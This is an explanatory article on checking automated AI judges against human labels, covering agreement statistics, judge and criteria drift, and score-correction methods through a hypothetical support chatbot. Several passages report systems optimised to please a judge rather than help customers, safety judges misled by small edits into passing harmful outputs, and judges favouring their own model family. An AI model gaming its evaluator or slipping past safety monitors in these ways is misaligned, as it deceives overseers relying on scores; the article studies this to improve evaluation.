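# Checking automated evaluators against human judgment: do AI evaluations stay valid?

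## What it means to check an automated evaluator

An automated evaluator is a program that scores the output of an AI system. It may be a formula, such as a check for whether the correct answer appears in the output, or a test program that runs the code a system has written. Increasingly, it is a language model, which researchers call a judge in this role. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a system and to monitor a system that customers already use. Meta-evaluation means checking whether an evaluator's scores mean what their users think they mean, usually by having people score some of the same outputs and comparing the results.

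A hypothetical online shop has a support chatbot that answers ten thousand questions a week. Nobody can read that many answers, and a formula would not grade them well. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) scored trivia answers by checking whether they contained a reference answer, but the same check would fail a chatbot that wrote "two weeks" where the reference has "14 days". So the shop sends each question and answer to a judge, with a page of instructions, and the judge marks the answer pass or fail. The shop's dashboard shows only the share of answers that passed, which is 85%. Before launch, support staff also marked 400 of the answers by hand. These marks, the human labels, are the shop's only evidence of how far it can trust the 85%.

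### Pairs, numbers and rubrics

The shop could have given its judge a different task. In pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In numerical scoring, it reads one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. In rubric scoring, it checks an answer against written criteria (does it state the right deadline? does it promise something the shop cannot do?), and a fixed rule can then turn the results into a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. A judge that scores answers singly may miss small differences between them, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results would if somebody replaces the judge model.

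Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, built a system much like the shop's at full scale. They drew 500 scenarios from workflows in about 350,000 real support transcripts and had 17 language models play the support agent opposite a simulated customer. A rule-based program checked that the agent had called the necessary tools and that the conversation had ended. Five judges then filled in the same rubric for every conversation. They classified the outcome, rated qualities such as adherence to the company's procedure from 1 to 5, and flagged any invented action. A conversation passed only if it ended properly, scored at least 4 on both following procedure and respecting the company's guardrails, contained no invented action, and failed no rule check.

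The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 90.6% of conversations according to the program, but between 33.8% and 58.6% according to the judges. Some of this gap is expected because the program checks much less. But the judges had the same rubric and transcripts, and they still differed by 25 percentage points. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, so a company could have used any of them to choose a model, but its estimate of how often the agent succeeds would have depended on which judge it used.

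### Reliable without being valid

Measurement theory, which social scientists developed to turn abstract concepts into numbers, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error.

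Suppose the shop runs its judge twice on the 400 answers that staff have marked, and the judge gives the same verdict on 396 of them. That is a very reliable judge. Then the shop sets the verdicts beside the human labels:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 280 | 20 |
| Staff fail | 60 | 40 |

The judge passes 340 answers, or 85%, and the staff pass 300, or 75%. Most of the disagreements are over the 60 answers that the judge passes and the staff fail. Nearly all of these are courteous and seem complete but give the wrong deadline for returns. The judge's instructions describe tone and completeness but do not include the returns policy, so the judge makes the same mistake every time and repeat runs will not expose it. Overall agreement is 80%, only five points above what a judge that passed everything would reach. Whether the score is valid also depends on its use.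 The 85% might be about right as an estimate of how many answers are courteous, but it is ten points too high as an estimate of how many customers got correct help.

Real judges can also score consistently without agreeing with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect match. The raters agreed closely with one another (0.967 on average), so disagreement among people does not explain the low correlations. Both models are far weaker than current judges, so these correlations may well not carry over, but consistency and agreement with people are separate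 properties whatever the model's size.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but measures nothing. The study asked seven automated judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed the correct verdict, as human annotators confirmed, for instance by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Most earlier tests of judges looked for unwanted changes of verdict, and a judge can do well on all of them while missing most of what it is meant to detect.

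Checking one automated judge against another is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both may be measuring the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together and one had the wrong destination in its instructions. When every agent could read its teammates' messages, a judge's count of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554 of the facts checked. Rodrigues had taken the rise as a sign that the error was spreading. But the judge was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, and many of the flagged messages were reports that a teammate had got the destination wrong. Three judges from other vendors reproduced most of the rise (0.20) when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong fact. When he counted only what an agent asserted as its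 own view, the same judges' labels showed no clear effect (−0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero). These judges have not yet been checked against human labels. If their labels are right, the original score measured the wrong thing, and any competent judge given the same instructions would have confirmed it. The shop would have the same problem if its judge failed every answer that mentions a wrong deadline, including answers that correct a customer's mistake.

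### Where the comparison with people comes from

Machine translation researchers had to check automated evaluators two decades before AI judges came into use. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a formula that scores a translation by the share of its words and short phrases that also occur in human translations, with a penalty for translations that are too short. They offered it as an "understudy" for human raters, who were slow and expensive. Twenty people rated translations of the same Chinese text by three commercial programs and two human translators, and the formula ranked the five in the same order as the raters did. Five years later, in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) made the same kind of comparison for eleven formulas, using more than 81,000 human judgments of translations. They took the human judgments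 "to be authoritative", an assumption that most later work has shared.

Zheng and colleagues applied the argument to language models in 2023. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six chat models, and asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, also voted on such pairs. On the first part of the questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. They inferred that a judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other can substitute for them.

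GPT-4 is long obsolete, but researchers still commonly defend automated judges by showing that they match human labels about as well as human annotators do. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, justifies its judge by its agreement with human labels on 82.6% of items, against 79.3% between the annotators themselves. The annotators could see the judge's written evidence while labelling, which may have drawn them towards its verdicts. In customer support, *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge and ordinary annotators with an expert's labels on 522 cases. The judge came closer to the expert on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

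Chehbouni and colleagues call this an argument from convergent validity, which justifies trusting a new measure by its correlation with an accepted one. The argument can be no stronger than the accepted measure, and they doubt that human labels are always trustworthy. They also found that researchers do not always give the judge the same instructions as the human raters. In studies that checked judges against one well-known set of human ratings of summaries, the instructions for rating "fluency" varied, and one study left the word undefined.

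An automated judge's agreement with people also depends on the answers being compared. In the MT-Bench results, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two chat models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. An agreement figure therefore describes a particular judge, set of answers and group of human labellers at the time of the comparison, and all of these can change later.

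### How a valid evaluation stops being valid

Suppose the shop adds its returns policy to the judge's instructions and repeats the comparison. The judge now passes 288 of the 300 answers that staff passed and 12 of the 100 that they failed. That makes 300 passes, so the dashboard shows 75%, the same as the staff's figure. The score is now valid for estimating how many answers are good, and a year later the dashboard still shows 75%.

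One possibility is that the judge has changed. The shop rents its judge from a model provider, and as *Who Drifted* (2026) notes, a version upgrade or an unannounced update can alter how such a judge scores. This is judge drift: the same answers now get different marks. A sudden jump on the dashboard would at least raise suspicion, although it would not tell the shop whether the judge or the chatbot had moved. A flat line raises none, and the two can cancel out. The score depends on three quantities: the share of answers that are good, the share of good answers that the judge passes (96%, from the comparison) and the share of bad answers that it passes (12%). If the share of good answers slips from 75% to 70% while an update makes the judge more lenient, so that it passes 26% of bad answers, then

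0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.75

and the dashboard does not move.

The questions can also change while the judge stays the same. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad, and a fifth of its customers now ask about customs duties. The chatbot gets only 40% of those questions right, but the judge has no customs rules to check against and passes 75% of those answers. Staff would now pass 68% of all answers, while the judge still passes 75%.

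Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, deliberately produced such a shift. They ran judges over streams of 500 turns from shopping-chatbot conversations, periodically rewrote the judges' prompts using human scores, and made the mix of human scores change abruptly after turn 214. The prompts stayed fixed between turns 164 and 265, so only the conversations changed. In one set of streams, the errors of a judge with a rewritten rubric were 58% smaller than the original prompt's just before the shift and 12% larger just after it. The rewriting had probably fitted the judge to the earlier conversations, though the experiment does not establish this. Kleinkop and colleagues call any such loss of agreement "judge drift", even when the judge itself is unchanged, so their term covers more than changes in how a judge marks the same items.

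People's criteria can change too. After a run of complaints, the shop's managers may decide that a good answer must also tell customers how to reach a human being. This kind of change in what people count as good is called criteria drift, and it often happens simply because people have seen more answers. Last year's human labels then reflect a standard that nobody holds any more. A steady score is no reassurance here, because the chatbot, the questions and the judge's instructions are the same as before, so the score would stay steady whether or not people's criteria had changed.

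Finally, the chatbot's replies may now satisfy the judge but not the customer. If the shop tries new versions every week and keeps whichever passes most often, it selects for anything that earns a pass, including habits that don't help customers, such as quoting the full returns policy in every reply. Translation researchers ran into this problem early. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) observed that the field had spent about five years optimising systems against formulas like BLEU, and argued that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

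*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in search engines. The study took the results that competing systems had submitted to a public evaluation, re-sorted them with Umbrela, which judges whether a document is relevant to a query, and scored the new rankings with both Umbrela's labels and human labels. Re-sorting improved the results by the human labels, but Umbrela's scores no longer showed how good the systems were. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels. The two sets of labels also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before re-sorting.

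Pressure of this kind usually raises a score. It can also keep a score level, if each week the chatbot's answers help customers less but appeal to the judge enough to make up the difference. The shop would not detect this from its 400 human labels, because they describe answers the chatbot no longer gives.

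## How agreement is measured, and what it leaves out

The simplest way to compare a judge with people is to count how often they give the same label, which is percent agreement. Suppose the shop's staff and its judge both mark a new batch of 100 answers, and each of them passes 90:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 82 | 8 |
| Staff fail | 8 | 2 |

The judge and the staff agree on 84 answers, but the judge caught only two of the ten that staff failed. The shop wants the judge mainly to find bad answers.

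Agreement is high because almost everything passes. A judge that passed 90 of the answers at random, without reading them, would on average pass 81 of the 90 good ones and fail one of the ten bad ones. That is 82 agreements, two fewer than this judge reached by reading the answers. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, conclude that percent agreement cannot be compared between studies. If 95% of items belong under one of two labels, two raters who each choose that label at random 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Random guessers also agree more often when they have two labels to choose from than when they have three.

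### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the most common correction. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

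When both raters fail the same number of answers, as here, the algebra in Artstein and Poesio's survey reduces kappa to the share of bad answers that the judge catches minus the share of good answers that it wrongly fails: 2/10 − 8/90 = 0.11. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with the same totals in which both raters fail five of the same items. This raises agreement only to 90%, but it raises kappa to 0.44. Jarmak also describes two evaluators that pass everything and so agree 100% of the time. Their kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

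Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, while pi uses the average of the two rates for both raters, so the results differ when one rater is more lenient. In the shop's original comparison on 400 answers, staff passed 75%, the judge passed 85% and they agreed on 80%, which gives a kappa of 0.385 and a pi of 0.375. The gap is usually small in practice. Artstein and Poesio explain that it arises because kappa counts some of the disagreement caused by different pass rates as chance. They recommend pi for reliability studies, where leniency is one of the errors a researcher wants to detect. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi after their first draft. In their study, judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could still give a system a score more than 10 points from the human one, whereas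 for judges with a pi above 0.80 the difference was at most about 5 points.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. For plain labels such as pass and fail, it is almost identical to pi. For numerical scores, researchers usually weight each disagreement by the squared difference, so a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5.

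### The same order with different scores

Researchers who have numerical scores often report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against people's scores. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures whether the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do. Suppose both score five answers from 1 to 5:

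| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The judge scores every answer one point higher than staff do, so the two never give the same score, yet both correlations are exactly 1. If an answer needs a 4 to pass, staff pass two of the five answers and the judge passes four. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0.44.

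The remedy is to report the errors themselves. Tiwari reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the judge's scores and people's, and the signed bias, which averages the same gaps with their plus or minus signs kept. Here both equal one point. A judge that scores half the answers too high and the rest too low by the same amount would have no bias but a large absolute error. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal reasoning, reports both correlations and the absolute error, and adds kappa for whether the work passes, the decision that matters most in German grading. It gives the same reason, that a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient can correlate well with people and still give scores far from theirs.

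A constant offset doesn't matter if the shop only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, but it makes the scores on the dashboard wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which found a median correlation with experts of 0.69 across 13 studies, therefore warns against treating correlation and agreement as the same kind of evidence.

Correlation also depends on how varied the items are, because answers are easier to rank when some are excellent and some terrible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of personality-like traits in language models, had people rate 300 responses chosen for their wide spread of scores, and acknowledges that this raises its agreement figures. Even so, correlations between judges and people ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference.

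| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do judge and people give the same label? | A judge that barely distinguishes good from bad, when most answers are good |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance, given each rater's own use of the labels? | Which label the errors fall on |
| Scott's pi | How far does it exceed chance, if both raters guessed at one shared rate? | Which label the errors fall on |
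| Krippendorff's alpha | How much smaller are disagreements than chance would make them, among any number of raters? | Whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Pearson correlation | How closely do the judge's scores follow a straight line against people's? | A constant offset or a stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | Does the judge put the answers in the same order? | How far apart the scores are |

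### Kappa depends on the mix of answers

One weakness of kappa is that it changes with how common each label is. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, illustrate this with two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided whether each was fit to breed. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all the verdicts were "yes" and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, leaving the seven disagreements as they were, kappa rose to 0.77.

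The same thing can happen to the shop without anybody altering data. After the shop added its returns policy to the instructions, the judge passed 96% of good answers and 12% of bad ones. With 75% of answers good, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.84. Suppose the chatbot improves until 95% of its answers are good, while the judge still passes the same percentages of good and bad answers. Agreement rises to nearly 96%, but kappa falls to 0.64. A team that tracked kappa every month would wrongly conclude that its judge was getting worse.

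There is a good defence of kappa. Artstein and Poesio argue that reliability means being able to tell the labels apart, and that when one label dominates, the real test is agreement on the rare one. Before the improvement, 88% of the answers the shop's judge failed were bad. Now only 54% are, because the judge still wrongly fails 4% of good answers and there are far more good answers. A fail verdict is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is bad, and the fall in kappa reflects this even though the judge hasn't changed.

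Some researchers replace kappa when labels are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason and reports, among other figures, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one. PABAK may be adequate for showing that annotators rarely disagree, but it is a poor check on a judge meant to find rare failures. The judge that caught two of the ten bad answers still has a PABAK of 0.68.

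Another replacement is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement moves in the opposite direction from kappa's as the labels become more balanced. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four AI systems that searched company filings for limits in debt agreements. When the study changed only the rule for which documents counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six. The changes were tiny, at most 0.016, but whether agreement appeared to improve or decline depended on the coefficient reported.

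Publishing the four counts in the table is safer because readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. They can also calculate two more useful figures, the share of bad answers the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly fails. These shares do not change merely because bad answers become rarer, but they can change if the remaining bad answers are of a different kind.

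These measures need a sample with enough bad answers. In the batch of 100, kappa would have doubled to 0.22 if the judge had caught one more bad answer and wrongly failed one fewer good answer. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, that a sample should contain each label often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If staff and judge each fail 10% of answers, that takes 500 answers. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 contains only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

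For these reasons, fixed cut-offs are hard to defend, and Artstein and Poesio call deciding on an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Krippendorff came to treat an alpha of 0.80 as the minimum for serious work, while others have proposed more lenient scales. The shop's judge would have dropped below Krippendorff's minimum, from 0.84 to 0.64, even though the judge itself had not changed.

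### Four assumptions about judges

An agreement coefficient, however carefully chosen, compares one set of labels with another and cannot show that either is right. In August 2025, Chehbouni and colleagues began a broader critique with this problem. They identified four assumptions behind widely cited work on automated judges: that the judges can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

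Their case against judges as stand-ins for people rests mostly on doubts about human labels. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in which researchers often gave raters vague definitions or none, so the raters interpreted the task differently. They also cite evidence that correlations can look artificially high when human raters are unsure. The best reply is that this objection counts as much against human evaluation. If the shop distrusts its staff's labels, it has a reason to write better instructions for them, but not to prefer them to a judge.

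There is also evidence that judges can match people where the criteria are clear. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges with people on rating the accuracy of answers. The judges it classed as human-like had average kappas of 0.781 to 0.816, compared with 0.801 between people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) interprets the literature as showing that well-prompted judges match or exceed human levels of agreement in subjective domains too.

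That last claim is too broad, because a judge may be a fair substitute for a human rater on one criterion and a poor one on another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' correlation with people was 88% as high as people's correlation with one another. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. The shop would therefore have to check accuracy and tone separately.

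On capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which judges followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the instructions, or confused one criterion with another, such as fluency with relevance. The studies that praised judges' explanations had not tested whether those explanations reflected how the judge reached its verdict. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless.

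These faults were found in particular models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, and later models may not share them. This seems true of one well-known fault, the preference for longer answers. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found this preference to be negligible. But removing known biases does not cure the insensitivity that they found in their own experiment. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit extended a claim to a new domain, but only 21.0% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may". A judge's general ability is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the particular mistakes the shop cares about, and the shop needs evidence about those mistakes. Better instructions can help, as they did when the shop gave its judge the returns policy.

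Developers now use language models to generate training data, to give feedback during training and to score the finished system. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, especially when the judge was closely related to the model that had produced the training data. They also worry that automated scoring makes it easier to tune systems to a leaderboard. They give Chatbot Arena as an example of a leaderboard with serious flaws, where some companies could test privately and disclose only their best results. But Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, so the example shows that competition can corrupt human evaluation as well. A developer can reduce favouritism by choosing a judge from an unrelated family and keeping some test questions private.

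More verdicts reduce random error but not systematic error. If the shop's first judge had scored every answer instead of a sample, its pass rate would have been more precise but still ten points too high.

Chehbouni and colleagues concede the most on cost, accepting that judges are generally cheaper than people and can spare workers from reading traumatic material. They compare the enthusiasm for judges with the early enthusiasm for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose data quality later declined and whose low pay drew criticism. They also list drawbacks that researchers tend to leave out, including lost income for annotators, energy use, and judges whose verdicts shift when a text mentions somebody's identity.

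Lost income and energy use are reasons to hesitate before using judges, but they do not make a score less accurate. Some measurement theorists count such consequences as part of validity, though the disagreement is partly about what the word means. By contrast, a judge that marks the same answer differently because of a customer's apparent gender is producing wrong scores. The usual price comparison also leaves out the cost of checking the judge. The shop paid staff to label 400 answers before launch, and it will have to pay again whenever the chatbot, the questions or the judge changes.

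### What a case for validity needs

Agreement with human labels is one of seven kinds of evidence in the framework that Chehbouni and colleagues adopt. Some of the other six matter a great deal for automated judges, and no agreement coefficient can provide them.

Agreement does not measure coverage, which is whether an evaluation includes every important part of the quality it is meant to measure. Measurement theorists call this content validity. For the shop, a good answer states the correct deadline, promises only what the shop can deliver, and suits the customer's country. If the page of instructions leaves out customs duties, and staff label answers using the same page, the judge and staff can agree almost perfectly while neither checks whether the customs advice is right. The shop would find the omission by comparing the page with the questions customers ask, not by calculating kappa.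 The labelled sample needs the same check because it may omit rare questions on which the judge fails.

A judge should also agree with the labels for the right reasons. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features to guess which of two answers was labelled as better. Across five public sets of labels, these predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time, including 67.4% for the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could reach much of its agreement on such sets by relying on the same features. The designers of one set, RewardBench, tried to stop length from revealing the correct choice by making the preferred response no longer than the rejected one. But this made the shorter response correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could do better than chance by preferring short answers.

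Shared mistakes are harder still to detect. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, a standard statistical model that infers the truth from several evaluators' labels gave a unanimous "no" from the four systems less than a 0.0001 chance of being wrong. But the labels would be the same if all four had missed the same limit, and no calculation on the labels alone can distinguish a correct "no" from a shared mistake. That requires outside evidence, such as a careful reading of the filing or an experiment that changes the one detail that should change the verdict.

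Finally, a score should predict outcomes that matter, a property called predictive validity. Suppose the shop tracks whether customers write again about the same problem within a week of each answer. If 9% do so after a passed answer and 30% after a failed one, the verdicts correspond to something customers experience. If the figures are 9% and 10%, the judge may agree closely with staff, but both are probably marking something that makes little difference to customers. This evidence is also imperfect, because some customers give up after a bad answer, and people with complicated problems often write twice however good the first answer was. The shop should therefore compare customers who asked similar questions and telephone a few of those who did not write again.

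## Correcting scores for a judge's errors

The shop's first judge reported a pass rate of 85% when staff would have passed only 75% of the answers. The shop rewrote the judge's instructions, but it could instead have kept the judge and corrected the pass rate. The answers that staff marked by hand show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and the shop could have used those error rates to calculate the true pass rate from the observed one.

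A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose the shop launches a second chatbot, for complaints, and scores it with a cheaper judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and whose specificity is 0.8. Some of the judge's passes go to good answers and some, wrongly, to bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

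Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 62% of the answers, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

The size of the judge's error depends on how good the chatbot is. The error is only two points here, but if the chatbot improved until 90% of its answers were good, this judge would pass only 83% of all its answers, and a real gain of 30 points would look like 21. The raw score is too high when fewer than two-thirds of the answers are good and too low when more are.

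Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models. They estimate the two rates from a human-labelled sample and calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in that sample and in the answers that only the judge has scored. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini pick the better answer in pairs from Chatbot Arena, used 10% of the human votes to estimate its error rates, and kept the rest to check the results. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human-judged win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

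### When the error rates no longer apply

Now suppose an update makes the shop's judge more lenient, so that its specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and nobody notices. The chatbot has not changed, and 60% of its answers are still good. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of them, and the old correction gives (0.66 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or about 66%. The corrected score has risen by about six points and the raw score by only four, so the correction made the false gain larger.

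*Who Drifted* observes that corrections of this kind treat a judge's errors as fixed, so the shop needs a separate way to notice that the judge has changed. Once it notices, it can easily update the correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a new judge can score the answers people have already labelled. The shop would then find a specificity of 0.7, and the formula would return 60% again.

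The correction can also fail when the chatbot changes. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good, not on which system wrote it. If that were true, a company could measure the rates once and reuse them for every system it tests. Fiedler tried this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Raw scores from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A second judge also reversed the ranking.

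The reason lies in the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which statisticians call Youden's J. It equals the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, so a judge that guesses has a J of 0. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for every system, along with the difference between systems. A large difference is a warning sign, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the differences in J were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap of 6 to 9 points between two models that were practically equal.

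Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model avoids the false certainty, but it requires twice as many labels and may still not show which model is better. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the resulting interval ran from 64 points worse for Gemma to 53 points better.

### How much the judge adds

Intervals become this wide because dividing by J also enlarges random error. Suppose the complaints chatbot has given 10,000 answers and staff have labelled 200 of them, chosen at random. With a J of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives 60% plus or minus 6.9 points. If the shop ignored the judge and reported the pass rate among its 200 labelled answers, the margin would be 6.8 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts would not make the estimate more precise.

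Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction does better than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and a judge barely above that level helps only when roughly half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena qualified, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini qualified. Because the result depends on the task as well as the judge, the shop can find out whether its judge qualifies only by measuring sensitivity and specificity on its own answers.

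### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses the 200 labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It ignores another piece of evidence, which is that staff passed about 60% of a random sample. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For a pass rate it takes three steps:

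1. Average the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 answers, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. This gives 0.62.
2. For each of the 200 labelled answers, subtract the judge's verdict from the staff's, then average the differences. In a typical sample staff pass 120 answers, of which the judge fails 12 (a difference of +1 each), and fail 80, of which the judge passes 16 (−1 each). The average is (12 − 16) / 200 = −0.02.
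3. Add the two averages. The estimate is 0.60.

The confidence interval combines the sampling error of the two averages:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000)

The first term is smaller than it would be for the labels alone, since 172 of the 200 differences are zero. The second is tiny because the judge has scored so many answers. The margin shrinks to 5.3 points.

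With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the labels do, which makes the interval wider than if the shop had ignored the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's scores a weight estimated from the labelled sample. A weight of 1 reproduces the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight for the shop is about 0.7. The last column of the table below shows the effective sample size, a term used in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

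| Method, with 200 labels | Margin of error | Labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 points | 200 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 6.9 points | about 190 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.3 points | about 330 |
| The same with the best weight | 4.9 points | about 390 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds generally for pass-or-fail judges in large samples. The weighted version has the smallest variance, followed by the original and then the sensitivity and specificity correction. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The weighted method's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, against 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity and specificity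 correction, which is most of the possible range. But the labelled sample was only 41 to 49 votes per comparison, and that many votes alone give an interval about 0.25 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, when two systems are compared, the share of human labels a judge saves is roughly the squared correlation between its score differences and people's. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves 81%. The table follows the same rule for a single system, where the judge's verdicts correlate at 0.71 with the staff's, so the shop needs about half as many labels.

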